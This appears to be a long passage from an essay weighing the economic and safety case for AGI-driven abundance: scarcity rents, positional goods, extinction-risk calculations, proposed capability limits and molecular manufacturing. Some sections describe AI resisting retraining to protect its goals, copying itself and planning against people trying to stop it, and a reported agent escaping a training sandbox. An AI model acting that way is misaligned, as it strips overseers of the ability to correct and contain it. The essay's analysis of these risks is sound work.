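The family's 2.5-fold gain depended on suppliers providing 2.5 times as much of the hard goods at the old price. A nursing home can expand, but nobody can add a plot to the middle of a finished street. Suppose the family had spent its $400 entirely on renting such a plot. Once food and clothes are free, it can offer $1,000, and so can every other family that wants to live there. They bid against each other until the plot costs $1,000. The family now has free food and clothes but lives where it did before, and the landlord collects an extra $600. That $600 is a scarcity rent, income that an owner earns because no more of the thing they own can be made.

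Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when automation raises such rents and when it lowers them. People in the model consume three things: a good that machines produce, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource, which one can think of as energy. Firms turn the resource into the machine-made good, and competition forces them to sell it at cost. Each person starts with some of the resource and perhaps some land, and people's liking for land and for the resource follows a logarithmic formula. The formula has a convenient consequence. Whatever the prices, people spend on land a fixed multiple of what they spend on consuming the resource directly. Since any of the resource that does not go into the machine-made good is left for direct consumption,

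total rent = *k* × (*M* − *qX*),

where *M* is the total amount of the resource, *q* the amount needed for one unit of the machine-made good, *X* the number of units people buy, and *k* the fixed multiple. Rents therefore rise only if *qX*, the real amount that society spends on the machine-made good, falls.

Suppose *M* is 1,000, *k* is 1, and machine-made goods use 600 units of the resource, so total rent is 400. Machines then become 100 times more productive. If people want only twice as many goods as before, making them takes 12 units, and rent rises to 988. If people want 100 times as many, the goods take 600 units again, and rent stays at 400. If people want 120 times as many, the goods take 720 units, and rent falls to 280.

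Which of these outcomes occurs depends on how quickly people tire of the machine-made good. When everyone starts with the same wealth, rents rise if doubling the quantity cuts the value of an extra unit by more than half, and fall if it cuts that value by less than half. In Song's simulation, productivity grows 100,000-fold. If a doubling cuts the value of an extra unit by about 71 per cent, the price of land rises by 7.1 units, nearly to the model's ceiling of 10. If a doubling cuts it by about 34 per cent, the price of land falls by 3.7 units, to almost zero.

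In Song's model, rents rise because people are easily satisfied, which leaves them with more to spend on land. This is a problem for advocates, whose best reason for thinking that material want can end is that people need only so much food, clothing and shelter.

The loaf of bread example from the case for abundance shows why this matters to poor people. Cheap labour, energy and materials cut the cost of the basket of necessities from $1,000 to $197, of which about $175 was payment for land. The calculation held land at its old price. If rents rose by 59 per cent, the basket would cost $300, all the money the poorest people had. If rents rose to 2.5 times their old level, as in the example of the street, it would cost $460, and they would still be in want although nearly everything except land was almost free.

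That is a bad case and probably not the likeliest one. Song finds that fixed supply alone does not guarantee a rent. In one simulation with a fixed stock of computer chips, steadily improving technology and constant demand, the rent on the chips falls from 64 to practically nothing because each chip produces more. In another, the chips' total output has a hard limit below what people want, and the rent rises from 446 to 607. Farmland may be more like the first case, since better crops and indoor farms would get more food from each hectare. A sea view is more like the second. City land lies somewhere between the two, and its price today partly reflects how close it is to jobs. If AGI did those jobs, many people could live somewhere cheaper.

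The model also leaves out several things that matter in practice. High rents encourage people to build upwards or open new districts, which adds to supply. A firm with a patent can charge far more than cost, so a product that is cheap to make may still have a high price. The model also assumes a fixed amount of the general resource, but AGI might capture much more energy, which by the formula would raise the ceiling on rents along with everything else. Song's numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The harm from higher rent depends on who owns the land, since a family that owns its plot pays the rent to itself.

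Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, raises a more basic doubt about models of this kind. Economists usually assume that courts and police enforce property rights, that only people consume, that their wants are fairly stable, and that one can count the separate parties in a market. An AGI might hold property and spend money on its own projects. It might copy or merge itself, and it might influence what people want as easily as parents influence a five-year-old. Kulveit calculates that if an analysis rests on ten such assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, all ten hold in only 0.6 per cent of cases. The calculation treats the assumptions as independent, and some of them are probably correlated, but he is right that precise equations do not make a doubtful premise more reliable.

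His objection weakens confident forecasts of slow growth or steady wages, but it does little to help the advocates' case. If machines could buy things for themselves, people would have to bid against them for land and energy, and both would become scarcer for people.

### Goods that depend on having more than others

Positional goods would stay scarce however much land or energy there was, because growth lets more people compete for them without increasing their supply. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). In his best-known illustration, one spectator at a parade sees better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, nobody sees any better. He thought that a growing part of a rich economy works this way. A degree helps its holder get a top job partly because other applicants lack one, and a quiet suburb stops being quiet once enough people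 can afford to move there.

Surveys can partly measure how much people care about relative standing. For *Is more always better?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 1998), 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health answered 12 questions about imaginary worlds. One question offered a choice between a world where you earn $50,000 and others earn $25,000, and a world where you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. Prices are the same in both, so choosing the first world means giving up half of what you could buy in order to be ahead. Harvard Magazine reported that 48 per cent of respondents chose it.

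Results from one university department may not hold elsewhere, and people give up nothing when they make a hypothetical choice. *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) put similar questions to 1,552 people across Germany in December 2022. Respondents could choose €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, €4,000 while others had €6,000, or no preference. Being ahead meant giving up a quarter of one's income, rather than half as in the earlier survey, yet only 32.8 per cent chose it. The share was 25.3 per cent for leisure and 16.4 per cent for debt. Their child's IQ was the only item on which more people chose relative than absolute advantage. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to want to be ahead, which suggests that the questions measured what they were meant to.

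Behringer and colleagues also found some sign that people satisfied with their income cared more about being ahead, though the link was statistically significant only in their fullest analysis. If it holds up, concern with rank would grow as material want shrank, much as Keynes expected.

Some economists distrust the research on relative income. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that people's choices show an interest in real income and little in relative income. For example, many people leave a middling position in a poor country for a low one in a rich country. The survey results are compatible with this migration if people care about both absolute and relative income, and care most about absolute income when they have little of it.

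Most positional losses do not leave people in poverty, though. Someone with €4,000 a month whose neighbours have €6,000 may envy them but can still afford food. A positional loss can amount to poverty when people compete for something everyone needs. If a town's only good hospital admits the highest bidders, a patient who is outbid can die. More hospitals would solve that problem, and AGI might well help to build them.

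Governments and companies have positional wants as well. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell lists military equipment, cybersecurity, legal services and marketing among what he calls contest goods, whose value depends on how much one's rivals have. In some contests, extra spending soon stops mattering. Once both sides of a court case have excellent lawyers, for example, the outcome depends mostly on the evidence. In a war, though, the side that spends more may win no matter how much both spend, so even an immensely productive economy could put an ever larger share of what its machines produce, and eventually most of it, into weapons that cancel each other out.

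### Whether people would keep paying for people

Human company and attention might also stay scarce. Robots might one day play music perfectly, but some listeners will still want a concert by people. Trammell calls goods like this human-intrinsic, because a person providing them is part of what the customer is buying. The number of people is limited, so if demand for their services lasted, those services would stay expensive and workers would still have something to sell.

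His own essay begins with a strong argument that demand would last. Suppose machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction and human-made services at most one, with each extra unit of either adding less than the last. Satisfaction is then 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. People in this example can live very well without any human services. Yet if each person has five units of machine-made goods and one of human services, 52 per cent of all spending goes on the human services. With ten units of machine-made goods, the share rises to about 99 per cent, because another machine-made good is worth almost nothing while the supply of people has not changed. The same condition drove up rents in Song's model, with land in place of human time.

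Trammell nevertheless thinks that human services will probably not dominate spending in the long run, because people are only one of many things in limited supply. Natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets and newly invented products would also compete for the money people save as other goods get cheaper. Mining already accounts for 1.2 per cent of American output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation account for less than 0.6 per cent.

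Time is limited too. A live performance takes an evening, and the better the alternatives become, the more that evening is worth. Trammell points out that there are many films he would pay not to watch. Similarly, a passenger who prefers driverless taxis would not take a taxi with a driver even if the ride were free. Human services could therefore lose customers, whatever their price, if machines offered a good enough way to spend the same hours.

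His most important argument is that people keep inventing new goods to spend money on. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would then spend nearly everything on songs. A thousand years later, almost nobody spends much of their income on songs, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Individual products also lose share to new ones. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, because other companies developed new drinks as demand for soda grew, and those drinks took most of the growth.

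Cunningham interprets history the same way. People once bought clothes from local tailors and listened to local musicians, but now they buy from catalogues and listen to recordings. Most seem to have accepted the loss of human contact in return for lower prices and more choice.

New goods support the case for abundance because they can substitute for scarce ones, but they also keep adding to the things people lack. Going without the latest entertainment does not leave what Keynes called an absolute need unmet, but going without a new cure for one's own disease does, and new cures are usually expensive at first.

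Trammell argues that competition for status need not create much demand for human services. A large human staff might show off wealth in a way that robots could not, but the very rich can also compete by owning things, including sports teams, newspapers and rocket companies. If wealth gathers in the hands of people who prefer to compete this way, they will spend little of it on human services.

He concludes that a taste for human services will probably slow the fall in labour's share of income without reversing it. People already spend more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch computers play it, although the computers are better, and he allows that no invention may ever replace Magnus Carlsen or Lionel Messi. But a few stars could earn enormous sums while everyone else's wages shrank to a tiny fraction of the economy.

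## The risk that comes with so powerful a technology

Both the people who hope for abundance and the economists who doubt it assume that humanity survives the arrival of AGI. But robots that build robots could build weapons just as quickly, and a machine that finds new medicines could find new poisons. Goertzel accepted this danger in a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He said that even a system less capable than people could kill everybody, for example if someone connected faulty code to an army's nuclear and biological weapons.

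### Goertzel's case for going ahead

Goertzel and Pitt thought in 2012 that builders could not guarantee a friendly AGI but could make one "significantly more likely than not". Their suggestions included teaching the machine ethics as it develops and keeping its early self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. A 70 per cent chance of success would meet their standard but leave a 30 per cent chance that the AGI would not be friendly.

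Their last suggestion was to build AGI sooner rather than later, because as computers become more powerful, it gets easier for people who care little about ethics to build one by brute force. They also expected any ban to fail. Once a breakthrough had made the value of AGI obvious, some countries would carry on whatever others agreed, and a ban that only careful countries obeyed would leave the work to careless ones. They pointed out that a forbidden research project, unlike a nuclear test, can't be detected from abroad. That point is weaker today, because training a leading model takes huge data centres full of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. It could become strong again if better algorithms let people do the same work with far fewer chips.

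Goertzel still holds most of these views. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he jokingly answered "π percent", because he thinks nobody has a rational way to estimate it. He did think 0.01 per cent sounded too low, since nuclear war and new biological weapons threaten humanity with or without AGI. In a 2010 blog post, he wrote that anyone who avoids building beneficial AGI because of speculative worries is killing his grandmother, whom advanced AI could have cured.

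Shapira then asked Goertzel what he would do with a dial that could double the speed of all AI research. Goertzel said he would prefer a dial that distinguished between developers, but would turn this one up because he thinks his own group will reach AGI first anyway. That gives other people little reason to agree, since the heads of several other laboratories could say the same and at most one of them would be right.

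His refusal to estimate the risk is a fair answer to people who say that doom is nearly certain, but it also weakens his own case. If nobody can tell whether the risk is 1 per cent or 50, they can't judge whether AGI is worth it either, so he needs some other reason to be confident that the world should hurry.

### A failure that nobody could correct

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued with Goertzel about AGI since the 1990s, thinks it will very likely cause human extinction. He and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, so it may end up with goals that only resemble the intended ones. While the system is weak, people can notice the difference and retrain it. A system strong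 enough to overpower people would have a reason to stop them, because retraining would change its goals. Safety methods that developers have tried only on weak systems would therefore have to work the first time on a strong one.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare building advanced AI to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but conditions in space are different, and nobody can repair a probe that fails on its way to Mars. As Bostrom (2026) explains in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, they want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms.

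Their argument depends on a fairly sharp change from systems people can correct to systems they cannot. If AI grows stronger gradually, and moderately capable systems fail in alarming but survivable ways, developers get more than one chance to get it right. This offers Goertzel little reassurance, because he told Shapira that AGI would probably become far more capable within six to twelve months of reaching human level.

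Goertzel's main reply is to the orthogonality thesis, Yudkowsky's premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Goertzel thinks it is probably true in principle but misleading, because the risk depends on which combinations are likely in practice, and developers will not pick a mind at random. He says a random child would not love him, but the children he raised turned out to be pretty nice people. Shapira objected that it is hard to know how much of a child's compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity is built in, and said that developers would have to design it into an AGI and then bring it out by working with the machine on beneficial projects.

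He also says he has a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI with the right design would probably stay compassionate as it rewrote itself. The argument works for a superintelligence, which could simulate the effects of a change to its code before making it, but he could not extend it to a machine of roughly human ability. He could not convince himself that an AGI that started out nasty would become kind.

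Goertzel thinks the most dangerous time is between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people would be trying to use early AGIs for their own ends and rival governments might race to upgrade theirs. His mathematics offers no guarantee for that period.

His group is learning from practice instead. It has built an agent called OmegaClaw that can rewrite its own code. The agent sometimes breaks itself or badly misunderstands what a user wants, so the group now has it try each change on a copy of itself first. This is ordinary, sensible engineering, but it works because the agent is too weak to resist, as Yudkowsky and Soares would point out.

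### What made earlier failures correctable

Advocates often point out that every technology carries risks and that people adopted fire, cars and aeroplanes anyway. The comparison is a good reason to proceed when people can survive a failure and learn from it. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the accidents to metal fatigue, and engineers built stronger aircraft. When chemists found that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is slowly recovering.

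Even with nuclear weapons, people have so far been able to learn from their mistakes. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react, and they corrected their calculations for later bombs. They could do so because the explosion, though much larger than expected, still ended on its own.

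Some harms keep growing by themselves. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads spread across the north of the country, and nobody has found a way to get rid of them. An AGI with bad goals would be even harder to remove, because it could copy itself much faster than toads breed and could plan against the people trying to stop it.

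Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They could not find out by trying it, because a failure would have been final. Instead, they calculated how fast the burning air would lose heat and concluded that the fire could not sustain itself. Nobody has a theory of AGI good enough for a similar calculation. Goertzel says developers will have to rely on a mixture of theory and practice, although he finds that unsatisfying.

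AI failures have been correctable up to now. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. People noticed the escape and dealt with it, which supports Goertzel's view that developers can learn as they go. But the escape also shows that containment can fail with a system weaker than the one Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

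### How much risk abundance could justify

Economists can treat the decision to build AGI as a bet. Suppose AGI will either kill everyone or multiply everyone's consumption by 100, and that death is worth 0 units of well-being and life at today's consumption is worth 5. The highest chance of death that a person should accept depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as consumption rises. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With a relative risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with 3, a quarter as much.

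With logarithmic utility, success is worth 5 + ln 100, or about 9.6 units, compared with 5 for life at today's consumption. If *p* is the chance of death, the bet is worth taking when (1 − *p*) × 9.6 is more than 5, which means *p* must be below 48 per cent. With a risk aversion of 2, consuming *c* times as much as today is worth 6 − 1/*c* units, so consuming 100 times as much is worth 5.99 and the limit falls to 17 per cent.

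| Consumption after success | Highest acceptable chance of death, logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times today's | 12 per cent | 9 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 10 times today's | 32 per cent | 15 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 100 times today's | 48 per cent | 17 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Unlimited | anything short of certainty | 17 per cent | 9 per cent |

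If people's material wants are as limited as advocates assume, they belong in one of the two right-hand columns, where the first tenfold increase brings most of the benefit and a second adds little. So the more easily people's wants are filled, the less risk is worth taking for abundance.

Poor people have more to gain, so they should accept more risk. With a risk aversion of 2, a person who consumes a third as much as the one in the example has only 3 units of well-being, and should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. But everyone would face the same risk of extinction, including those with little to gain. And if ordinary growth or aid tripled the poor person's consumption, the highest risk that person should accept would fall back to 17 per cent.

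Charles Jones, the economist who helped develop the weak-link models, studied this trade-off in more detail in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He starts from an estimate, based on Americans' choices about safety, that a year of life is worth roughly $250,000, or about six times average annual consumption. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but adds a constant yearly risk of extinction. The model implies that society should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, exceeds the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

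If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, that ratio is 10. The value of life rises as people get richer, and society should stop when it reaches 10, up from 6. With logarithmic utility this takes 40 years, and people end up 55 times richer after accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2 it takes four and a half years, for a gain of 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is only 5, which is below 6, so society should not start at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so his results are most useful for showing how much depends on numbers that nobody knows.

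In his second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. If they turn it down, consumption still grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | 10 per cent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 per cent growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
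| Almost logarithmic | 35 per cent | 93 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Risk aversion of 2 | 4.9 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 29 per cent |
| Risk aversion of 3 | 1.9 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 26.5 per cent |

With a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only about 7 per cent. The limit would be 14 per cent if the economy did not grow without AGI, but it is half that because people would still get richer, only more slowly.

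### Longer lives and future generations

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, halving the death rate, which would let people live for 200 years on average, does far more to justify the gamble than even infinite consumption. With almost logarithmic utility, infinite consumption does more. For most people, a fourth house adds little if they already have three, but an extra decade of life keeps more of its value and can be weighed directly against the chance of dying early. Anyone who thinks extra consumption loses value as quickly as a risk aversion of 2 or 3 implies, and still wants to defend a large risk, has to rely much more on medicine than on abundance.

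Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, it cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would also prevent later generations from existing. The acceptable risk falls to zero as their weight approaches that of people today. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too.

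The 91 per cent figure depends on a doubtful assumption in Jones's model, that a society which rejects AGI keeps today's death rate for ever. Human doctors would probably reduce that rate a good deal over a few centuries without AGI. AGI would then only make the improvement happen sooner, which would be a small gain compared with a future of thousands of generations.

Bostrom, who was an early optimist about superintelligence but warned about its goals, weighs the risk by considering only people who are alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone alive will die. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at a 20-year-old's death rate people would live for about 1,400 years on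 average. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *p* below about 97 per cent.

That figure depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom's later calculations often discount future years by 3 per cent a year, and applying that rate to the simple model lowers the limit from 97 to about 44 per cent. He also assumes that extra years lose only a little of their value. On the curve he uses, a person should accept a 40 per cent chance of dying today in return for doubling the years they have left, which few people would do.

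Adding up life-years also treats a 90 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 90 per cent of people, chosen at random. Jones makes the same simplification and notes that many people feel the two are different. The surgery comparison has a weakness too, because a patient decides for himself, while a laboratory that launched a superintelligence would decide for everyone. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds Bostrom's support for moving fast abhorrent in present circumstances.

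Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch AGI, and he does not recommend accepting a 97 per cent risk. To illustrate his reasoning with round numbers, suppose an AGI launched today would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise end all deaths. About 62 million people, just under 1 per cent of humanity, would die during a year's wait, although there is a 20 per cent chance that the launch would have killed them anyway. The wait is therefore worth it if a year of safety research lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Research might easily do that early on, but it might not once researchers have solved the easier problems, so the delays Bostrom finds best are usually months or a few years.

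Bostrom thinks that safety research will progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He recommends developing AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would fall in the period Goertzel considers the most dangerous. A company that had just built AGI would have to leave it in the laboratory while its rivals caught up. Bostrom also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

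For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, the deaths during the delay count for much less. The main reason not to wait is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, wipes out humanity first. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, waiting would be worthwhile even if safety improved much more slowly. Bostrom deliberately leaves this perspective out, and writes in his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that choosing the best date overall would mean taking other important considerations into account.

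### Getting the benefits without AGI

All these calculations compare AGI with a world that lacks most of its benefits. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rejects that comparison in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes AGI as combining high intelligence, broad generality and the autonomy to act without supervision. He argues that the danger comes mainly from having all three together, and that most of what people want from AI does not require the combination. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can help cure diseases without being able to run a company. He wants governments to block AGI and superintelligence, partly by limiting computing power, and to encourage powerful tools that stay under human control.

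If he is right, the case for taking a large risk becomes much weaker. Suppose safe tools could make people 10 times richer and AGI could make them 100 times richer. With a risk aversion of 2, choosing AGI over the safe tools raises well-being from 5.9 to 5.99 units, which justifies a risk of only 1.5 per cent. With logarithmic utility, the same choice would justify a risk of 24 per cent.

It is harder to say whether tools short of AGI can do so much. They could probably provide much of the cheaper energy, better materials and new medicines on which the argument for abundance relies. They could not take over all human work, because a system that could would be AGI, so labour would stay fairly expensive, which would help people who live on wages.

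It may also be difficult to stop at tools. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that any government could tell an advanced search engine from an early AGI. They mention a workshop where a dozen experts tried to devise tests of progress towards AGI and reached no firm conclusion. Companies also have commercial reasons to give their tools more autonomy, since customers will pay more for a program that books the whole trip than for one that lists the flights. Aguirre's proposal would need rules that withstand that commercial pressure for decades.

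### Agreeing on limits

Some of the companies building these systems now say they want limits too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

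One of their reasons goes beyond the usual worry that an AI might have bad goals. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the post as saying that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". On that view, Goertzel's compassionate superintelligence would be a problem even if he managed to build it.

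OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, predicting the next word is as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower scores are better. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had published its own scores a few days earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as admitting that this helps competitors but saying that shared safety measures are more urgent.

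In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's scores in return and offered to work on shared measures. He also explained why perplexity alone would make a poor limit. Perplexity measures a model after the first stage of training, when the model has learned only to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as coding and solving scientific problems, and becomes much more useful without any change in the score. A company could therefore obey the limit and do more reinforcement learning instead.

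Vladimir Ivanov estimated the size of this loophole in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast as the best scores overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

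The proposal also leaves out what would make it binding. Constantin points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it or what would happen to one that did not. Downes (2026), commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a company that publishes its scores at least gives others something to check. But if those who set a limit can also loosen it, its strictness depends on the evidence they require before doing so.

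A firm limit on AI near human ability would still allow most of the abundance Shulman describes, since his machine workers need not be cleverer than the best people. But it would be less safe than it sounds, because even with only a few hundred machine workers for every person, there would be too few people to supervise them all, and people would have to trust some of the machines to watch the others.

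## Whether machines could make nearly everything cheaply

Premise 2 is that if developers build an AGI that people can control, nearly everything people need will become very cheap to make. In the bread example, cheap labour lowered the price of a loaf from $4.00 to $1.33, and any further fall had to come mostly from cheaper energy and materials. Goertzel and Pitt named molecular manufacturing as a way to make goods this cheaply, while most of the more recent advocates expect robots to build many more ordinary factories.

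### Building with molecules

In a chemical plant, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide. Drexler proposed fixing a reactive molecule to a machine's arm and pressing it against the exact spot where its atoms should go, a process called mechanosynthesis. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he described a factory that would fit on a desk. Its smallest arms would join molecules into parts, conveyors would carry the parts to larger arms, and the largest would assemble finished products, including more factories like it. Making an arm a million times shorter lets it move back and forth a million times as often, so each kilogram of machinery could process a million times as much material in the same time.

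Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought molecular assemblers, machines that would build things atom by atom, were physically impossible. He argued in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, that the fingers would be too fat to fit, and that atoms would stick to them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the debate that followed between him and Drexler.

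Drexler answered that his machines had no such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another, so an arm only has to hold the molecule. Enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry in living cells without fingers. Smalley replied that they work only in water and cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said that his factory would contain neither enzymes nor water, because arms would bring the molecules together instead of a liquid. In his last letter, Smalley granted that pushing two molecules together causes a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short".

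The point about water was weak, since manufacturers already grow silicon crystals and diamond films without it. Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, reports in *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* that he wrote in 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the point. The point about the short list was much better, and only experiments could settle it.

A few years later, the US National Research Council reviewed the question in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). The report accepted that Drexler's calculations used established science, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions the factories he proposed could perform, how often they would make mistakes, how fast they would run or how much energy they would waste. The tools for building them did not exist, and showing on a computer that a structure would be stable does not show how to make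 it. The committee recommended funding experiments.

Researchers have now done some of those experiments. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, employs a large team that includes Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who have worked on Drexler's idea for decades. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's method. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally examines a surface with a sharp tip. In this method, molecules standing upright on a surface act as the tips, and a flat silicon chip above them is the building site. To add carbon, the researchers use molecules that end in a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. They remove the iodine, switch off the voltage, and lower the chip until the carbon bonds to a chosen spot. When they pull the chip away, the carbon comes with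 it.

*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports placing a pair of carbon atoms at the intended position in 184 of 197 attempts (93 per cent). The team also joined a second pair to the first to make a four-atom chain. Their most difficult step, completing two such chains side by side, worked 27 times out of 32. The largest pattern they made was an X of 18 carbon atoms.

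Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, removed silicon atoms. On bare silicon, the molecule Cowie's team had used added carbon only about half the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Blue's team designed a molecule with slightly shorter legs and carbon in place of one germanium atom, and it removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

These reactions happen in a vacuum, without water, enzymes or fingers, so Smalley was wrong to think that simple mechanical motion could not do precise chemistry. His list of reactions that can be done this way is still short, though. The carbon work takes place at 4 degrees above absolute zero. With a 93 per cent success rate per step, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

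The amount of material is an even bigger problem. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. One arm placing a million pairs of atoms a second, roughly the speed Drexler hoped for, would need 800 million years to assemble a gram. Making a gram an hour would take about seven trillion arms. Only machines that build more machines could supply that many, and nobody has made one at this scale.

AGI might solve these problems sooner than people would, but it could not reduce the minimum energy that physics requires to turn ore into metal. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* notes that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. A molecular factory would therefore save energy mainly by making products that need less material. Premise 2 would be in doubt if it depended on molecular factories, but ordinary factories may be enough.

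### Factories that copy themselves

An economy's doubling time is how long it takes to double its output. At 3 per cent growth a year, it is about 23 years. If a country's robots, mines, power stations and factories could together duplicate themselves within a year, the doubling time would be one year, and after ten years output would be 1,024 times as large.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls such growth an industrial explosion. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss three phases of it in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*: AI directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without people, and finally atomically precise manufacturing takes over. They consider the case for doubling times as short as a week.

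The most detailed estimate comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder starts from US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, what equipment each industry owns, and how fast that equipment wears out. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machinery. He replaces the workers with robots and computers, then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which the whole system can reproduce itself. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* summarises his main result as roughly annual doubling, even with heavy regulation.

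He assumes that AGI can do all the work, that nobody invents anything else, that a robot costs about $30,000, and that its owners reinvest everything it helps to produce. *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, the technical version, also assumes that factories run much longer hours than they do now. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* relaxes the assumption that production methods stay as they were in 2017.

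| What Binder assumes | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| Methods of 2017, everything reinvested | about a year |
| The same, with delays for construction | well under two years |
| Half of output goes to consumers | 20 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories keep today's hours | just over two years |
| Solar or nuclear power replaces fossil fuels | nearer two years than one |
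| Methods redesigned for robots, or borrowed from earlier decades | four to eight months |

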